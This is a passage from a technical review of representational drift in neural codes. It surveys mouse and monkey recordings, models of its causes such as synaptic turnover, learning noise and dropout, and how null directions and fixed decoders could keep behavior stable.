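$$\Delta w = \rho(w)(kH + \xi)$$

where $H$ strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, $k$ sets the size of this effect, $\xi$ is random change, and $\rho(w)$ makes stronger connections change more. With normal vision, contours at all angles keep reinforcing the existing connections and limit random drift. With the goggles, the same reinforcement pulls neurons towards the one visible angle. Like the piriform model, this one treats drift as mainly the result of random synaptic change that experience can restrain. In the hippocampus, however, more experience went with more change in spatial tuning, so exposure does not stabilize every code.

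Drift also occurs beyond V1. Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, analyzed public recordings from six visual areas in hundreds of mice that watched natural movies. One set came from imaging in three sessions on different days, and the other from electrodes in a single session. In all six areas, responses to the movies became less similar over minutes and over days. As in the hippocampus, changes in how strongly cells fired were largely independent of changes in their tuning.

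This distinction helps explain why visual codes can look stable in one analysis and unstable in another. Deitch and colleagues compared responses to gratings over tens of minutes. Firing rates changed in every area, but in most areas they found no significant change in tuning. Measuring only preferred orientation therefore misses part of the drift.

### Changes in gaze and behavior

Changes in gaze could explain why researchers find more drift with movies than with gratings. A grating's stripes repeat across the screen, so a small change in gaze matters less than it does with a movie.

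Yuan and colleagues found that people's gaze shifts over repeated viewings of a picture, and they used a simulation to test whether such shifts could produce drift. They dimmed the parts of each picture that a person had looked at less in a given session, then fed the result to an artificial network that imitates the visual system. The network's weights never changed, but in all four of its layers, its responses to the same picture became less similar as the gap between sessions grew.

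The simulation shows that changes in gaze can cause drift-like activity, but the researchers did not record from any neurons, so it does not show how much of the drift in real brains these changes cause. The number of sessions between two viewings also explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how much the gaze patterns differed.

Marks and Goard tracked the pupils of four of their mice. Large eye movements were rare, the average eye position changed little between sessions, and neither eye movement nor pupil size had a clear relationship to drift. They also mapped which part of the screen each neuron responded to. A lasting shift in where a mouse pointed its eyes should have moved these locations, but they hardly moved. These checks could miss a change in the order or timing of brief glances during the movie. Responses to the scrambled movie also drifted, which is some evidence that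 changed glances didn't cause the drift, because that movie contained no recognizable objects that a mouse could learn to look at. However, this test involved only two mice.

Some of the drift that researchers measure may also reflect changes in the animal's running or alertness. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Sadeh and Clopath in which accounting for running speed and pupil size reduced the apparent drift in several cortical areas. This effect seems to be small for preferred orientation. Bauer's team found that preferred orientation varied slightly between running and resting within a session, but too little to explain the drift over several days. When they excluded the half of the changes that running and arousal were most likely to have affected, overall drift was almost the same.

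In the parietal cortex, differences in behavior between runs accounted for much less of the change in neural activity than the passage of time did. The piriform experiment controls for behavior less well. Schoonover's team argues that changes in alertness would have made responses fluctuate around a mean, whereas the differences accumulated. But the gaze study shows that behavior can also change cumulatively, so this argument doesn't rule out a gradual change in how the mice sniffed. Such a change would still have to explain why responses to familiar odors drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones in the same sessions.

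Behavior seems to explain little of the drift in preferred orientation and in the parietal cortex, and an unknown share of the drift in responses to natural images, so these studies don't give a general percentage. Behavior may explain more of the drift in people, because human vision depends heavily on where the fovea, the sharp center of the retina, is pointing, and mice have no fovea. Roth and Merriam reported in 2023 that responses in human V1 also drift. Each point in a brain scan combines the activity of many thousands of neurons, so random gains and losses among neighboring cells would largely cancel out. Drift in a scan therefore probably involves changes that many neurons share, and a change in gaze is one possible cause.

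### Conflicting results from motor areas

Evidence from areas that control movement is more divided. Many experiments have found stable activity in the motor cortex, but others have found that the tuning of individual neurons changes while the population's representation of a practiced movement stays stable. Rokni and colleagues took the second view in *Motor learning with unstable neural representations* (2007).

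Part of the disagreement may come from recording methods. Marks and Goard point out that in many early electrode studies, researchers followed few neurons and could not always tell whether they had found the same cell again. Electrodes also detect frequently firing cells more easily than rarely firing ones. In V1, neurons with stronger responses were slightly more stable, so a sample of mostly very active cells could make a region look more stable than it is.

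The type of neuron may matter too. In 2016, William Liberti reported a mixture of stable and changing activity in HVC, an area that controls song in zebra finches. Marks and Goard describe evidence from HVC and the mouse motor cortex that inhibitory neurons are considerably more stable than excitatory ones, though they note a conflicting report. This difference does not extend to the visual cortex, where they found that inhibitory neurons in V1 also drifted more in response to the movie than to gratings.

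### Why some regions drift more than others

Driscoll's team suggested that areas close to the senses or to movement need stable codes, while areas that link the two need flexibility to learn new associations. The parietal results and the stable responses to gratings in V1 fit this idea. The piriform cortex does not fit it, because it receives odor signals directly from the olfactory bulb and its code still drifts almost completely within a month.

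Comparisons within the visual system are also evidence against the idea that codes simply become less stable from sensory areas to higher ones. Deitch and colleagues found that V1 was less stable than LM, an area that receives signals from it, at every timescale they measured. Among the visual parts of the thalamus, the one closer to the eye also drifted faster. These comparisons are more reliable than comparisons between laboratories, because all the mice saw the same movies and the researchers used the same measures in every area.

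Schoonover and colleagues propose that how much a region's code changes depends more on its pattern of wiring than on its distance from the senses. Inputs to V1 form an orderly map of the visual field. If a neuron loses one synapse, the replacement will probably carry a signal from a similar place, so the neuron's response changes little. Inputs from the olfactory bulb are scattered across the piriform cortex without any obvious order, so a replacement may carry a completely different signal.

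A similar explanation could account for why V1's responses to a movie change more than its responses to gratings. Neurons that prefer the same orientation have many connections with one another, which may help keep their responses to gratings stable. Neurons that respond to the same moment in a movie probably have fewer such connections. Marks and Goard favor this explanation, and found that the correlations between neurons also changed more for the movie than for gratings. But this explanation does not obviously show why V1 drifts more than LM.

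Frequent experience could also be responsible. A mouse sees edges at every angle all day but encounters a particular laboratory movie or odor only occasionally. The effect of daily exposure in the piriform cortex supports this explanation, and the goggle experiment shows that everyday experience influences the direction of drift in V1. The two explanations are compatible, since experience could strengthen the connections that keep a response stable. Both imply that a region has no single rate of drift, because the rate also depends on the stimulus and how often the animal encounters it.

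An animal might cope with drift in one region by relying on another. The olfactory bulb sends its relatively stable signals to several areas besides the piriform cortex, so a mouse may be able to recognize a dangerous smell without using the drifting code. This explanation is much less plausible for the maze task, because the mice chose only slightly better than chance when the researchers suppressed the parietal cortex.

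## What makes neural codes move

Drift is possible because many settings of a network's connections give the same behavior. If only one setting worked, any lasting change to a connection would make the animal perform worse. This redundancy allows drift but does not cause it, and neuroscientists have proposed several causes that predict different kinds of drift.

### One behavior, many settings

The simplest network with internal activity has two sets of connections. An input $x$ passes through the weights $W_1$ to produce hidden activity $h$, the activity of the neurons between input and output. The weights $W_2$ then turn $h$ into the output $y$:

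$$h = W_1x, \qquad y = W_2h = W_2W_1x$$

The network is linear, which means that its neurons simply add up their weighted inputs. Now take any matrix $Q$ that has an inverse $Q^{-1}$, and replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$. The hidden activity changes from $h$ to $Qh$, but the output does not change, because $Q^{-1}$ undoes $Q$:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

With a single hidden neuron, the weights are two ordinary numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Suppose the task requires their product to be 6. On the first day the weights are (2, 3), and a researcher who records the hidden neuron finds that multiplying its activity by 3 gives the right answer. The weights then move to (3, 2) and later to (6, 1). For the input $x = 1$, the results are:

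| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Hidden activity | Network's output | Researcher's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| (6, 1) | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The network's output stays correct because its own readout weight falls from 3 to 1 as the hidden activity rises, while the decoder's error grows. Movement in a null direction differs because the readout stays fixed, and it requires at least two hidden neurons so that one can compensate for the other. Both kinds of movement stay on the solution manifold, the set of all connection strengths that give a network the same input-output behavior on its task. In this example, the manifold is the curve $w_1w_2 = 6$.

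*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives equations for the entire solution manifold of two-layer linear networks. On much of this manifold, the hidden activity can take almost any form. For a task that linked items to places in a hierarchy, the paper presents a solution whose hidden patterns, plotted as points, form an elephant. In a simulated random walk along the manifold, the network's output stayed correct throughout, but a decoder fitted to the hidden activity at the start quickly became inaccurate.

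Networks with nonlinear neurons have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. Their analysis shows which solutions exist, but it doesn't explain how a brain would get from one to another. A solution manifold is also defined for a particular task, so two networks on it may still respond differently to inputs outside that task.

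### How noisy weights narrow the choice

Two networks with the same output can differ in how well they tolerate fluctuations in their weights. If both weights in the one-neuron network receive small, independent random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error in the output for $x = 1$ is

$$\sigma^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \sigma^4$$

The sum $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is 13 for the weights (2, 3) and 37 for (6, 1). Among weights that solve the task, its lowest value is 12, when both weights equal $\sqrt{6}$. Both (2, 3) and (6, 1) solve the task perfectly when nothing fluctuates, but small fluctuations cause almost three times as much error at (6, 1) because its sum is larger.

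Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. The solutions that best tolerate noisy weights are those with the smallest combined size of hidden activity and readout weights. Among these solutions, the hidden patterns can rotate or reflect together, but the task fixes how similar the patterns for different inputs are. Neither tolerance of noisy inputs nor good performance on new data imposes this restriction.

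Synapses fluctuate constantly, so the brain may favor solutions of this restricted kind, which would limit drift but not stop it. A rotation of the activity patterns can still change the tuning of every neuron and make an old decoder useless. The patterns rotate this way in a model by Qin and colleagues (2023), which uses a different learning rule.

### Random changes in synapses

The most direct candidate cause is synapse turnover. *Statistical learning and representational drift* (Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel, 2025) reviews evidence that synapses change even when neurons are inactive, because receptors move around and proteins break down and need replacing. If this causes drift, codes should change with time alone. Firing rates in the hippocampus do change in this way, and the piriform code drifted substantially for odors that mice smelled only once every eight days.

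Eppler and colleagues also cite the goggle experiment, in which restricted vision changed the direction of drift but hardly its size. This suggests that random change causes much of the drift, while Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that fire together, steers it. Likewise, in recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, learning to fear a sound only biased changes that were already under way. In a later analysis of the same recordings, a model reproduced the long-term changes in correlations between neurons only if it included both random and Hebbian changes.

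Random turnover can't explain stable behavior, because it doesn't keep a network on the solution manifold. If $w_1$ rises from 2 to 3 and $w_2$ stays at 3, the output becomes 9 instead of 6. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that turnover by itself would gradually return learned weights to their unlearned state, so the animal would forget.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a simulation of a network whose hidden weights changed at random. When the readout weights were frozen, the network's performance deteriorated substantially. When learning continued, the readout weights kept adjusting to the hidden ones and the error stayed small. Random synaptic change therefore seems to require some form of error correction to keep performance stable, and continued learning is an obvious candidate.

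### Noise in continued learning

Continued learning can also cause drift by itself. Artificial networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, in which the training program adjusts every weight slightly after each example or small batch to reduce the error. Different examples lead to slightly different adjustments, so the weights may keep fluctuating after performance has stopped improving.

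Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out what this jitter does in a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. When an update pushes the weights off the solution manifold, later updates tend to pull them back. Nothing pulls them back along the manifold, so small movements in that direction accumulate into a random walk. For random inputs, the rate at which a hidden pattern rotates is

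$$D = \frac{1}{16}\,\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}\,(n-1)(n+2)$$

where $D$ describes the growth of the squared angle of rotation per training step, $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each update), $n$ is the number of inputs, and $\gamma$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because it keeps the network from reproducing its input exactly, so every example still calls for a small correction. If $\gamma$ is 0, the trained network makes no errors and $D$ is 0 too. Halving both $\eta$ and $\gamma$ makes the rotation about 128 times slower.

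The model also predicts that the code for a frequent stimulus drifts more slowly. According to the formula for large networks, if one stimulus appears in half of the training steps, its $D$ is about 46% of the value for the other stimuli. Daily exposure to an odor also slowed drift in the piriform cortex, but the sizes of the two effects are not comparable, because $D$ describes a squared angle and the researchers did not fit the model to the mice's exposure to odors. The model's weights change only during learning, so it can explain drift between test days only if the mice were learning from other smells on the days between.

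Another prediction of the model could help distinguish learning noise from synapse turnover as a cause of drift. In the model, learning noise rotates the hidden patterns only within the dimensions they already occupy, while random noise added equally to all the weights would also push them into new dimensions.

### Drift with a direction

In that model, all solutions are equally good, and the random walk has no preferred direction. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak found that noisy learning can favor some solutions over others. They trained a network to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor, and many hidden neurons became tuned to position. The network's error soon stopped falling, but they kept training it with a little noise in every update. Over a much longer period, fewer and fewer neurons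 remained active, and those that did carried more information about position. When they used gradient descent without noise, nothing changed after the initial learning.

They explain this with an error function shaped like a valley, $E = (xy)^2$. The error is 0 along the line $y = 0$, but the valley's sides are steeper where $x$ is larger. Suppose noise knocks the network off the valley floor to $x = 3$, $y = 0.1$. The downhill direction there is $(-0.06, -1.8)$. Almost all of the next step leads back to the floor, but a small part leads towards lower $x$, where the valley is flatter. If noise keeps knocking the network off the floor, these small parts add up and the network gradually moves towards lower $x$.

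In the one-neuron network, the steepness of the sides is proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the same sum that determines how much damage noise in the weights does. Noise would therefore tend to move the weights away from (6, 1) and towards equal values. In the corridor network, flatter regions have more silent neurons, because a small change in the weights does not affect a neuron well below its firing threshold.

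Ratzon and colleagues divide noisy learning into three overlapping phases:

1. The network learns the task, and its performance and activity both change quickly.
2. Performance is stable, but the network slowly moves towards flatter solutions. The number of active neurons and other overall properties of the code change.
3. These overall properties are stable too, but the tuning of individual neurons keeps changing indefinitely.

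They looked for the second phase in CA1 recordings from four laboratories, which lasted between 200 minutes and 11 days. In three of the experiments the environment was new to the animals, and in the fourth they had three to five days of experience in it. In all four, the number of active cells or the share of place cells fell, while the average cell became more informative about position. In a fifth experiment, by Geva and colleagues, the mice had already spent six to nine days in the environment, and neither measure changed. The model predicts this pattern, but the experiments differed in species, recording method and enclosure as well as in the animals' experience.

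### Silencing neurons at random

The kind of noise also matters. In *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) first described how activity drifts in the mouse visual cortex, then looked for a kind of noise that would make an artificial network drift the same way. They used public recordings of 73 mice that watched a movie and of smaller groups that had to lick when a picture changed.

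In both sets of recordings, population activity for a given stimulus drifted most along the directions in which it already varied most from trial to trial. Strong responses also tended to weaken while other neurons took over. Part of this weakening could be a statistical effect, because some of the responses picked out as strongest in one session will have been strong by chance and will look weaker in the next.

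Aitken and colleagues then trained networks to classify photographs and kept training them after their accuracy had leveled off. With only the noise from sampling different examples, the hidden activity barely drifted. This is compatible with Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's formula, which gives very slow drift when the learning rate and the penalty are small. Aitken and colleagues also tried adding five kinds of noise. All five caused drift, but dropout, a common training method that temporarily silences randomly chosen neurons at each step, matched the drift in the mice best.

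The neurons with the most variable activity seemed to contribute most to drift. Ordinary dropout silenced an average of 42 neurons at each step. When the researchers mainly targeted the most variable neurons, silencing 17 was enough to produce similar drift. Silencing the same number of the least variable neurons produced little drift.

In the brain, inhibitory cells that suppress many of their neighbors in an irregular pattern might have a similar effect. This is speculation, because the match is in the direction of drift and doesn't identify a mechanism. The time course also fits poorly with other experiments. In these recordings, most of the difference between responses was already there after a day, and the average angle between them grew by less than 1 degree for each extra day between sessions, over gaps of one to nine days. In the piriform cortex, the difference kept accumulating for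 a month.

### Storing new memories

Animals keep learning after an experiment's task is over. If new memories use some of the same synapses as old ones, storing them will alter the old activity patterns. Eppler and colleagues describe a model by Devalle and colleagues (2025) in which continuous Hebbian learning can account for the main experimental observations of drift. According to *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, the model implies that drift may be an unavoidable result of overwriting synapses to store more memories.

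Devalle's model offers a way to reconcile conflicting experimental results. Repeated exposure slowed drift in the piriform cortex, but more experience was associated with more change in hippocampal tuning. In the model, repeated exposure to a stimulus can stabilize its code or speed up its drift, depending on how much the network learns about other stimuli between exposures.

If new memories drive drift, neural codes should usually drift faster in animals that learn more. The available experiments don't support this prediction. New learning did not noticeably speed up day-to-day drift in the parietal cortex, and time in a novel environment slowed drift in the hippocampus. Laboratory mice also learn in their home cages, so one more task may add little to their total learning, but that would not explain why the novel environment slowed drift.

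Van der Veldt and colleagues distinguish two ways in which new learning could affect an old code. The brain might restrict the changes to directions that the old task doesn't use, in which case the old memory would need no repair. Or new learning might damage the old memory a little, and further plasticity might then restore performance on the old task with a slightly different arrangement of weights. In the second case, drift would result from repeated repairs.

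If so, the way a code drifts should depend on how the brain protects old memories. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) tests this by comparing networks trained with different methods for learning tasks in sequence. The amount and organization of drift reflected how each method limited changes to the weights. Neuroscientists might therefore be able to infer from drift which kind of learning rule a brain region uses, although several causes acting together would make this difficult.

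### Changes in excitability

Tuning can also change while every synapse keeps its strength. In the model by Haimerl and Machens, neurons inhibit one another, and each neuron's excitability varies from day to day. In a small version with six neurons, each with a different preferred direction, a neuron that becomes less excitable fires less and inhibits its neighbors less. The neighbors then respond more to inputs near its preferred direction, so their preferred directions shift towards it. If the neuron falls silent, its neighbors make up for most of its lost output, and the network's output becomes only slightly less accurate in that direction.

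If changes in excitability cause drift, the drift should be limited. Connection weights give each neuron a fixed underlying direction, and changes in its neighbors' excitability can shift its measured preference only so far from there. Even after a long time, the shifts in preferred direction should cluster around zero. Random changes in synapses don't have this limit. When Haimerl and Machens added noise to Hebbian learning in their small network, the shifts eventually spread evenly over all possible angles.

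The larger model reproduced published data on the rate at which neurons joined and left the code in the parietal cortex, and on the decline in similarity between activity patterns in the olfactory cortex. Shifts in preferred direction peaked around zero in both the model and the motor cortex data, although more neurons in the model had shifts near zero. In the hippocampus, place cells that fell silent and later became active again usually had their fields in almost the same place, as expected if their connections had hardly changed.

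The hump is weak evidence, because synaptic drift would also produce one before it had time to spread out. Preferred orientations in the visual cortex move so slowly that a recording would have to last much longer than a month to show whether the shifts reach a limit. The piriform cortex is harder to explain with the model, because training a decoder on several days of data revealed no fixed readout there.

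These causes can act together. A more excitable neuron fires more, which makes Hebbian changes to its synapses more likely, and every change to a synapse gives later learning something to correct. Measuring how much each cause contributes in a given region is a more realistic aim than finding a single cause of drift.

### Possible uses of drift

Drift might be useful for recording when something happened. In the Stanford experiment, the more time separated two sessions, the fewer place cells they had in common. A brain region that could compare an old pattern with the current one might therefore use the overlap to estimate how long ago a memory formed. *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features* (Wang, de Laittre and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that gradual changes in hippocampal activity help animals remember the order of events.

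Drift could also link memories formed close together in time. According to the memory allocation hypothesis, which Aitken and colleagues discuss, the most excitable neurons at a given moment are the most likely to take part in a new memory. If excitability changes slowly, two events on the same afternoon will recruit many of the same neurons, and recalling one may help bring back the other. Events a month apart will share fewer neurons. There is some support for this in the parietal cortex, where neurons that had recently responded to familiar cues were more likely than others to respond to new ones.

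Neither proposal follows from the recordings alone, because a researcher may be able to estimate a date from neural activity that the animal never uses for that purpose.

Drift may also make memories more robust. In *Stability through plasticity*, Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) simulated a layer of 12 neurons that received signals from 15 input neurons and had to give the correct output for eight inputs. Each neuron was silent if its total input was 0 or less, and its activity stopped rising once the input reached 5. After the network learned the task, its weights wandered at random among settings that gave exactly the same outputs.

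The number of neurons with intermediate activity fell, although nothing in the simulation rewarded this. A neuron has an activity of 3 only if its input is exactly 3, but any input of 0 or less silences it, and any input of 5 or more gives maximum activity. When the weights can grow large, far more combinations of weights put many neurons at these extremes than in between, so a random walk through the combinations spends most of its time there.

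Neurons at the extremes also protect the output from noise. Adding 1 to an input of −4 leaves a neuron silent, whereas adding 1 to an input of 2 raises its activity from 2 to 3. Random changes to the network's weights therefore caused smaller errors after it had drifted. Learning new memories also did less damage to old ones if the network had time to drift in between.

This differs from Braun's result, in which small weights are the most robust, because the two models use different neurons. Neurons in Braun's linear network respond to every change in their input, so large weights only amplify errors. In Natrajan and Fitzgerald's network, large weights can push neurons into ranges where small changes have no effect.

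The robustness also makes new memories harder to learn, because a neuron that doesn't respond to small changes in its weights provides no information about which changes would help. Networks with large weights learned fewer new memories. Natrajan and Fitzgerald solve this with a step they call allocation. Before the network learns a new memory, they reset the relevant inputs to the middle of the neurons' range, where learning works well, and drift then makes the memory robust. With this step, a network in their simulations could store as many memories as it had input neurons. But to do this without disturbing old memories, their procedure needs information about all past and future inputs, which a brain doesn't have. They suggest that temporary changes in excitability might have a similar effect, though probably with some damage to older memories.

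Natrajan and Fitzgerald's model makes a main prediction that is still untested: the inputs to silent neurons should lie just below the firing threshold soon after learning, then spread out as the code drifts, with many falling far below it. A rival theory holds that excitation and inhibition balance each other and keep neurons close to the threshold. Researchers could compare the two by measuring the voltage inside silent neurons at different times after learning. The falling number of active cells in CA1 isn't enough to confirm Natrajan and Fitzgerald's model, which attributes it to sparse solutions being more common, because Ratzon's model also predicts it, as a result of noise favoring flat solutions.

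### Drift as a by-product

Van der Veldt and colleagues argue that drift is a by-product of a brain that can learn new things without losing old ones. They accept that moving among solutions may make some memories more robust, but they do not think drift itself improves the ability to keep learning. Artificial networks show how a useful process could have drift as a side effect. After long training, they often become worse at learning anything new. One remedy is to reset some of their weights or pull them back towards their random starting values, much as the brain replaces synapses. This restores the ability to learn and can also change the hidden-layer activity for old tasks.

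Dropout randomly silences neurons during training, which stops a network from relying too heavily on particular neurons and improves its performance on new data. If the brain does something similar, it may gain the same benefits, but they would come from the silencing, and the resulting drift might not add anything.

Wang and colleagues report that neuroscientists have not agreed on whether drift is a defect or a useful feature. In mouse visual cortex, they found that 90 minutes of drift impaired the decoding of fast-changing motion five to six times as much as that of slowly changing scenery. They suggest that drift may encourage the brain to process the two separately. But the codes for fast-changing motion might just be easier to disturb, so uneven drift is not evidence of a purpose.

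The by-product view is more cautious, because all the proposed causes would produce drift whether or not it was useful. To show that drift has a function, researchers would have to reduce it and find that the animal loses something. One possible method is to inhibit granule cells in the dentate gyrus, which markedly reduced drift in CA1 in the experiment that tried it. If mice treated this way still remembered places but confused the order of their visits, that would support the time-stamping proposal. The experimenters would also have to show that the inhibition had not directly damaged the memory of order.

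## Readout subspaces that drift leaves mostly alone

One proposed explanation for stable behavior is that drift mostly happens in null directions, which do not affect the readout. In symbols, the readout's weighted sum is

$$y = Wr$$

where $r$ is the list of firing rates, $W$ holds the readout weights, and $y$ is the output that guides behavior. When activity changes by $d$, the output becomes $W(r + d) = Wr + Wd$. If $Wd = 0$, the output stays the same, however large $d$ is.

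With the readout $y = r_1 + r_2$, a change in activity from (3, 1) to (1, 3) leaves $y$ at 4. If activity goes to (1, 4) instead, the change is (−2, 3), which is the sum of (−2.5, 2.5), which has no effect on $y$, and (0.5, 0.5), which raises $y$ by 1. Any change in activity splits this way into a part in null directions and a part in the readout subspace, the few directions that affect the readout.

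Null directions usually far outnumber the directions a readout uses. If a readout extracts three quantities from 100 neurons, its subspace has at most three dimensions, which leaves at least 97 null ones. Rule and colleagues point out in their 2019 review that even random drift would then lie mostly in null directions. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) states that many models of drift go further and assume that drift has a structure that preserves whatever the task depends on.

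A direction is null only for a particular readout. If another brain region responds to the difference $r_1 - r_2$, the change from (3, 1) to (1, 3) flips its input from 2 to −2. A population that sends output to several regions can therefore drift harmlessly in fewer directions.

### Preparing a movement without making it

The idea of null directions is best known from research on how the brain prepares movements. In 2014, Kaufman and colleagues recorded from two motor areas of the cortex in monkeys that could see a target but had to keep still until a signal to reach for it. During the delay, neurons in both areas changed their firing in ways that depended on the direction of the coming reach. Both areas send signals to the spinal cord, yet the muscles did not respond.

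Kaufman and colleagues proposed that preparatory activity stays in null directions, so the total signal to the muscles does not change. The standard explanation had been that preparatory activity is a weaker version of the activity that causes movement, too weak to set off the muscles. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* says studies like Kaufman's found that once movement starts, activity passes into different dimensions, where it closely resembles muscle activity.

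This explanation is disputed. Lebedev (2017), in the commentary *Cortical activity in the null space*, argues that the null-space model appears to contradict some earlier recordings. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a part of the monkey cortex that helps the eyes follow a moving object. Preparatory firing there predicted the eye movement, which is evidence that the firing does not lie in a null direction. They propose that this area sets how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. Increasing that strength has no effect when there is no motion, so the eyes can stay still without a null direction.

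Even where null directions explain why the muscles stay still during preparation, null activity may matter a great deal. The review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes it as essential to the computation, although it doesn't drive the muscles directly. Cortical neurons are connected to one another, so null activity can shape what enters the readout subspace a moment later. Drift in a direction that looks null at one instant could therefore still disturb behavior. Preparation is also very brief compared with drift, so these experiments don't show that a brain can keep changes out of the readout subspace for weeks.

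### What redundancy can and cannot do

A large population can protect a readout even if nothing steers drift into null directions. Suppose the readout averages $N$ neurons, and each neuron's firing rate drifts independently with variance $s^2$ per day. After $t$ days, the change in each neuron has variance $ts^2$. The readout adds up $N$ such changes and divides by $N$, so its error has variance

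$$\frac{1}{N^2} \times N t s^2 = \frac{t s^2}{N}$$

If $s$ is 1 spike per second, a typical neuron has changed by about 5.5 spikes per second after 30 days. The average of 100 neurons has changed by about 0.55, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.055.

But the error keeps growing. If the animal can tolerate an error variance of $E^2$, a fixed readout lasts about $NE^2/s^2$ days. Ten times as many neurons make it last ten times as long, but if drift avoids the readout only by chance, the readout eventually fails with any finite number of neurons.

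This result is the same whether neurons drift gradually or suddenly. Micou and O'Leary found that tuning in the parietal and visual cortex sometimes jumps, which a random walk with small steps would not produce. A neuron with a 1% chance each day of moving 10 spikes per second up or down has the same daily variance as a neuron that moves 1 spike per second up or down every day. The error of a fixed average therefore grows equally fast in both cases.

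Independence matters much more. If the changes in any two neurons have a correlation of $c$, the variance becomes

$$t s^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)c\right]$$

If drift has a correlation of only 0.01 between neurons, averaging 10,000 of them works no better than averaging 100 independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. There is some reason to doubt that neurons drift independently. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports recordings of more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions over 47 days. The similarity of activity between sessions fluctuated, and the fluctuations were correlated between every pair of regions. However, regions could drift more at the same times while their neurons change in unrelated directions, and averaging would then work as well as it does when drift is independent.

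Drift with a limit, as in Haimerl and Machens's model of changing excitability, would be less harmful because the error would eventually stop growing. A large enough population could keep the error small indefinitely.

### One decoder for many days

In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) tested how far null directions can explain stability in real recordings. They reanalyzed parietal data from four of the mice that Driscoll and colleagues had recorded in a 4.5-meter, T-shaped virtual maze, and decoded each mouse's position, speed and view angle.

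A decoder fitted and tested on the same day had an average error of 47 centimeters for position, 9.6 centimeters per second for speed and 13.8 degrees for view angle. Guessing would give errors of about 1.5 meters, 20 to 25 centimeters per second and 20 to 30 degrees. On a given day, about ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode the task fairly well, but the best neurons to use kept changing. In every mouse, at most 1% of the cells were consistently among the most useful tenth, and at most 13% were consistently in the top half.

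To compare days, the researchers used only neurons that they could identify in every session. This left 101 to 146 neurons per mouse, in seven to ten sessions over 7 to 15 days. Decoders fitted to a single day made larger errors the further the test day was from the day of fitting, in either direction. This would be expected from the changes in tuning, since 60% of the neurons strongly tuned to location had changed their tuning within two weeks, and 80% within the 30 days of the original experiment.

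When a decoder fails on later days, the activity may still contain a stable signal that the decoder missed. Suppose that on Monday two neurons fire in proportion to a mouse's position $x$, so the activity is $(x, x)$. By Friday the second neuron has lost its tuning, and the activity is $(x, 0)$. A decoder with weights (0.5, 0.5) is right on Monday but gives only half the true position on Friday. The weights (1, 0) are right on both days, but Monday's data alone give no reason to choose them over (0.5, 0.5).

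Rule and colleagues looked for weights of this kind by fitting a single decoder $M$ to all the sessions together. They minimized

$$\sum_d \lVert x_d - M^\top r_d \rVert^2$$

where $x_d$ is the mouse's position, speed or view angle during session $d$ and $r_d$ is the activity. In all four mice, this fixed decoder was only slightly less accurate than decoders fitted separately for each day, though the difference was statistically significant. In one mouse, its error for position was roughly 47 centimeters.

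A fixed decoder might do this well on any redundant code, so the researchers compared the result with simulated random drift. They used random weights to turn real activity from the first day into an invented "position", then changed those weights at random from day to day, just enough for single-day decoders to lose accuracy as fast as they had in the mice. A decoder fitted to many days of this simulated drift did substantially worse than one fitted to the recordings. Redundancy alone therefore does not explain the result, and drift in the parietal cortex is not purely random.

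Drift may be easier to work around because it uses few directions. When Rule and colleagues confined the simulated drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of those available, the fixed decoder did about as well as it had on the recordings in three of the four mice. The fourth mouse had little data, and its single-day decoders transferred poorly between days. They acknowledge that other kinds of structure could also explain the result.

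Changes in behavior probably contributed little to the drift. The mice's forward speed varied slightly from day to day, and a classifier given ten seconds of movement could identify the session a little better than chance. Only one mouse showed a clear trend. It gradually slowed, which may account for some of the apparent drift in its cells. The main results also held in the other three mice.

### Drift does not avoid the directions that matter

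If a mechanism kept drift in null directions, drift should overlap less than random changes do with the directions that encode behavior. Rule and colleagues found that it overlapped more. They measured this with

$$\phi^2 = \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma\, \Delta}{\lvert\Delta\rvert^2\,\lambda_{\max}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\phi - \phi_0}{1 - \phi_0}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in average activity between two sessions at the same point in the maze. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activity varies within a session, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance along the direction of greatest variation. The value of $\phi$ for a random change is $\phi_0$. The score $\rho$ is 0 at chance and 1 if drift lies entirely along the direction of greatest variation.

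Suppose that 100 neurons vary together in only one direction. A random change would have a $\phi_0$ of 0.1, the square root of 1/100, because on average a hundredth of its squared length lies along any given direction. A change at 60 degrees to the direction of variation has a $\phi$ of 0.5, so $\rho$ is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

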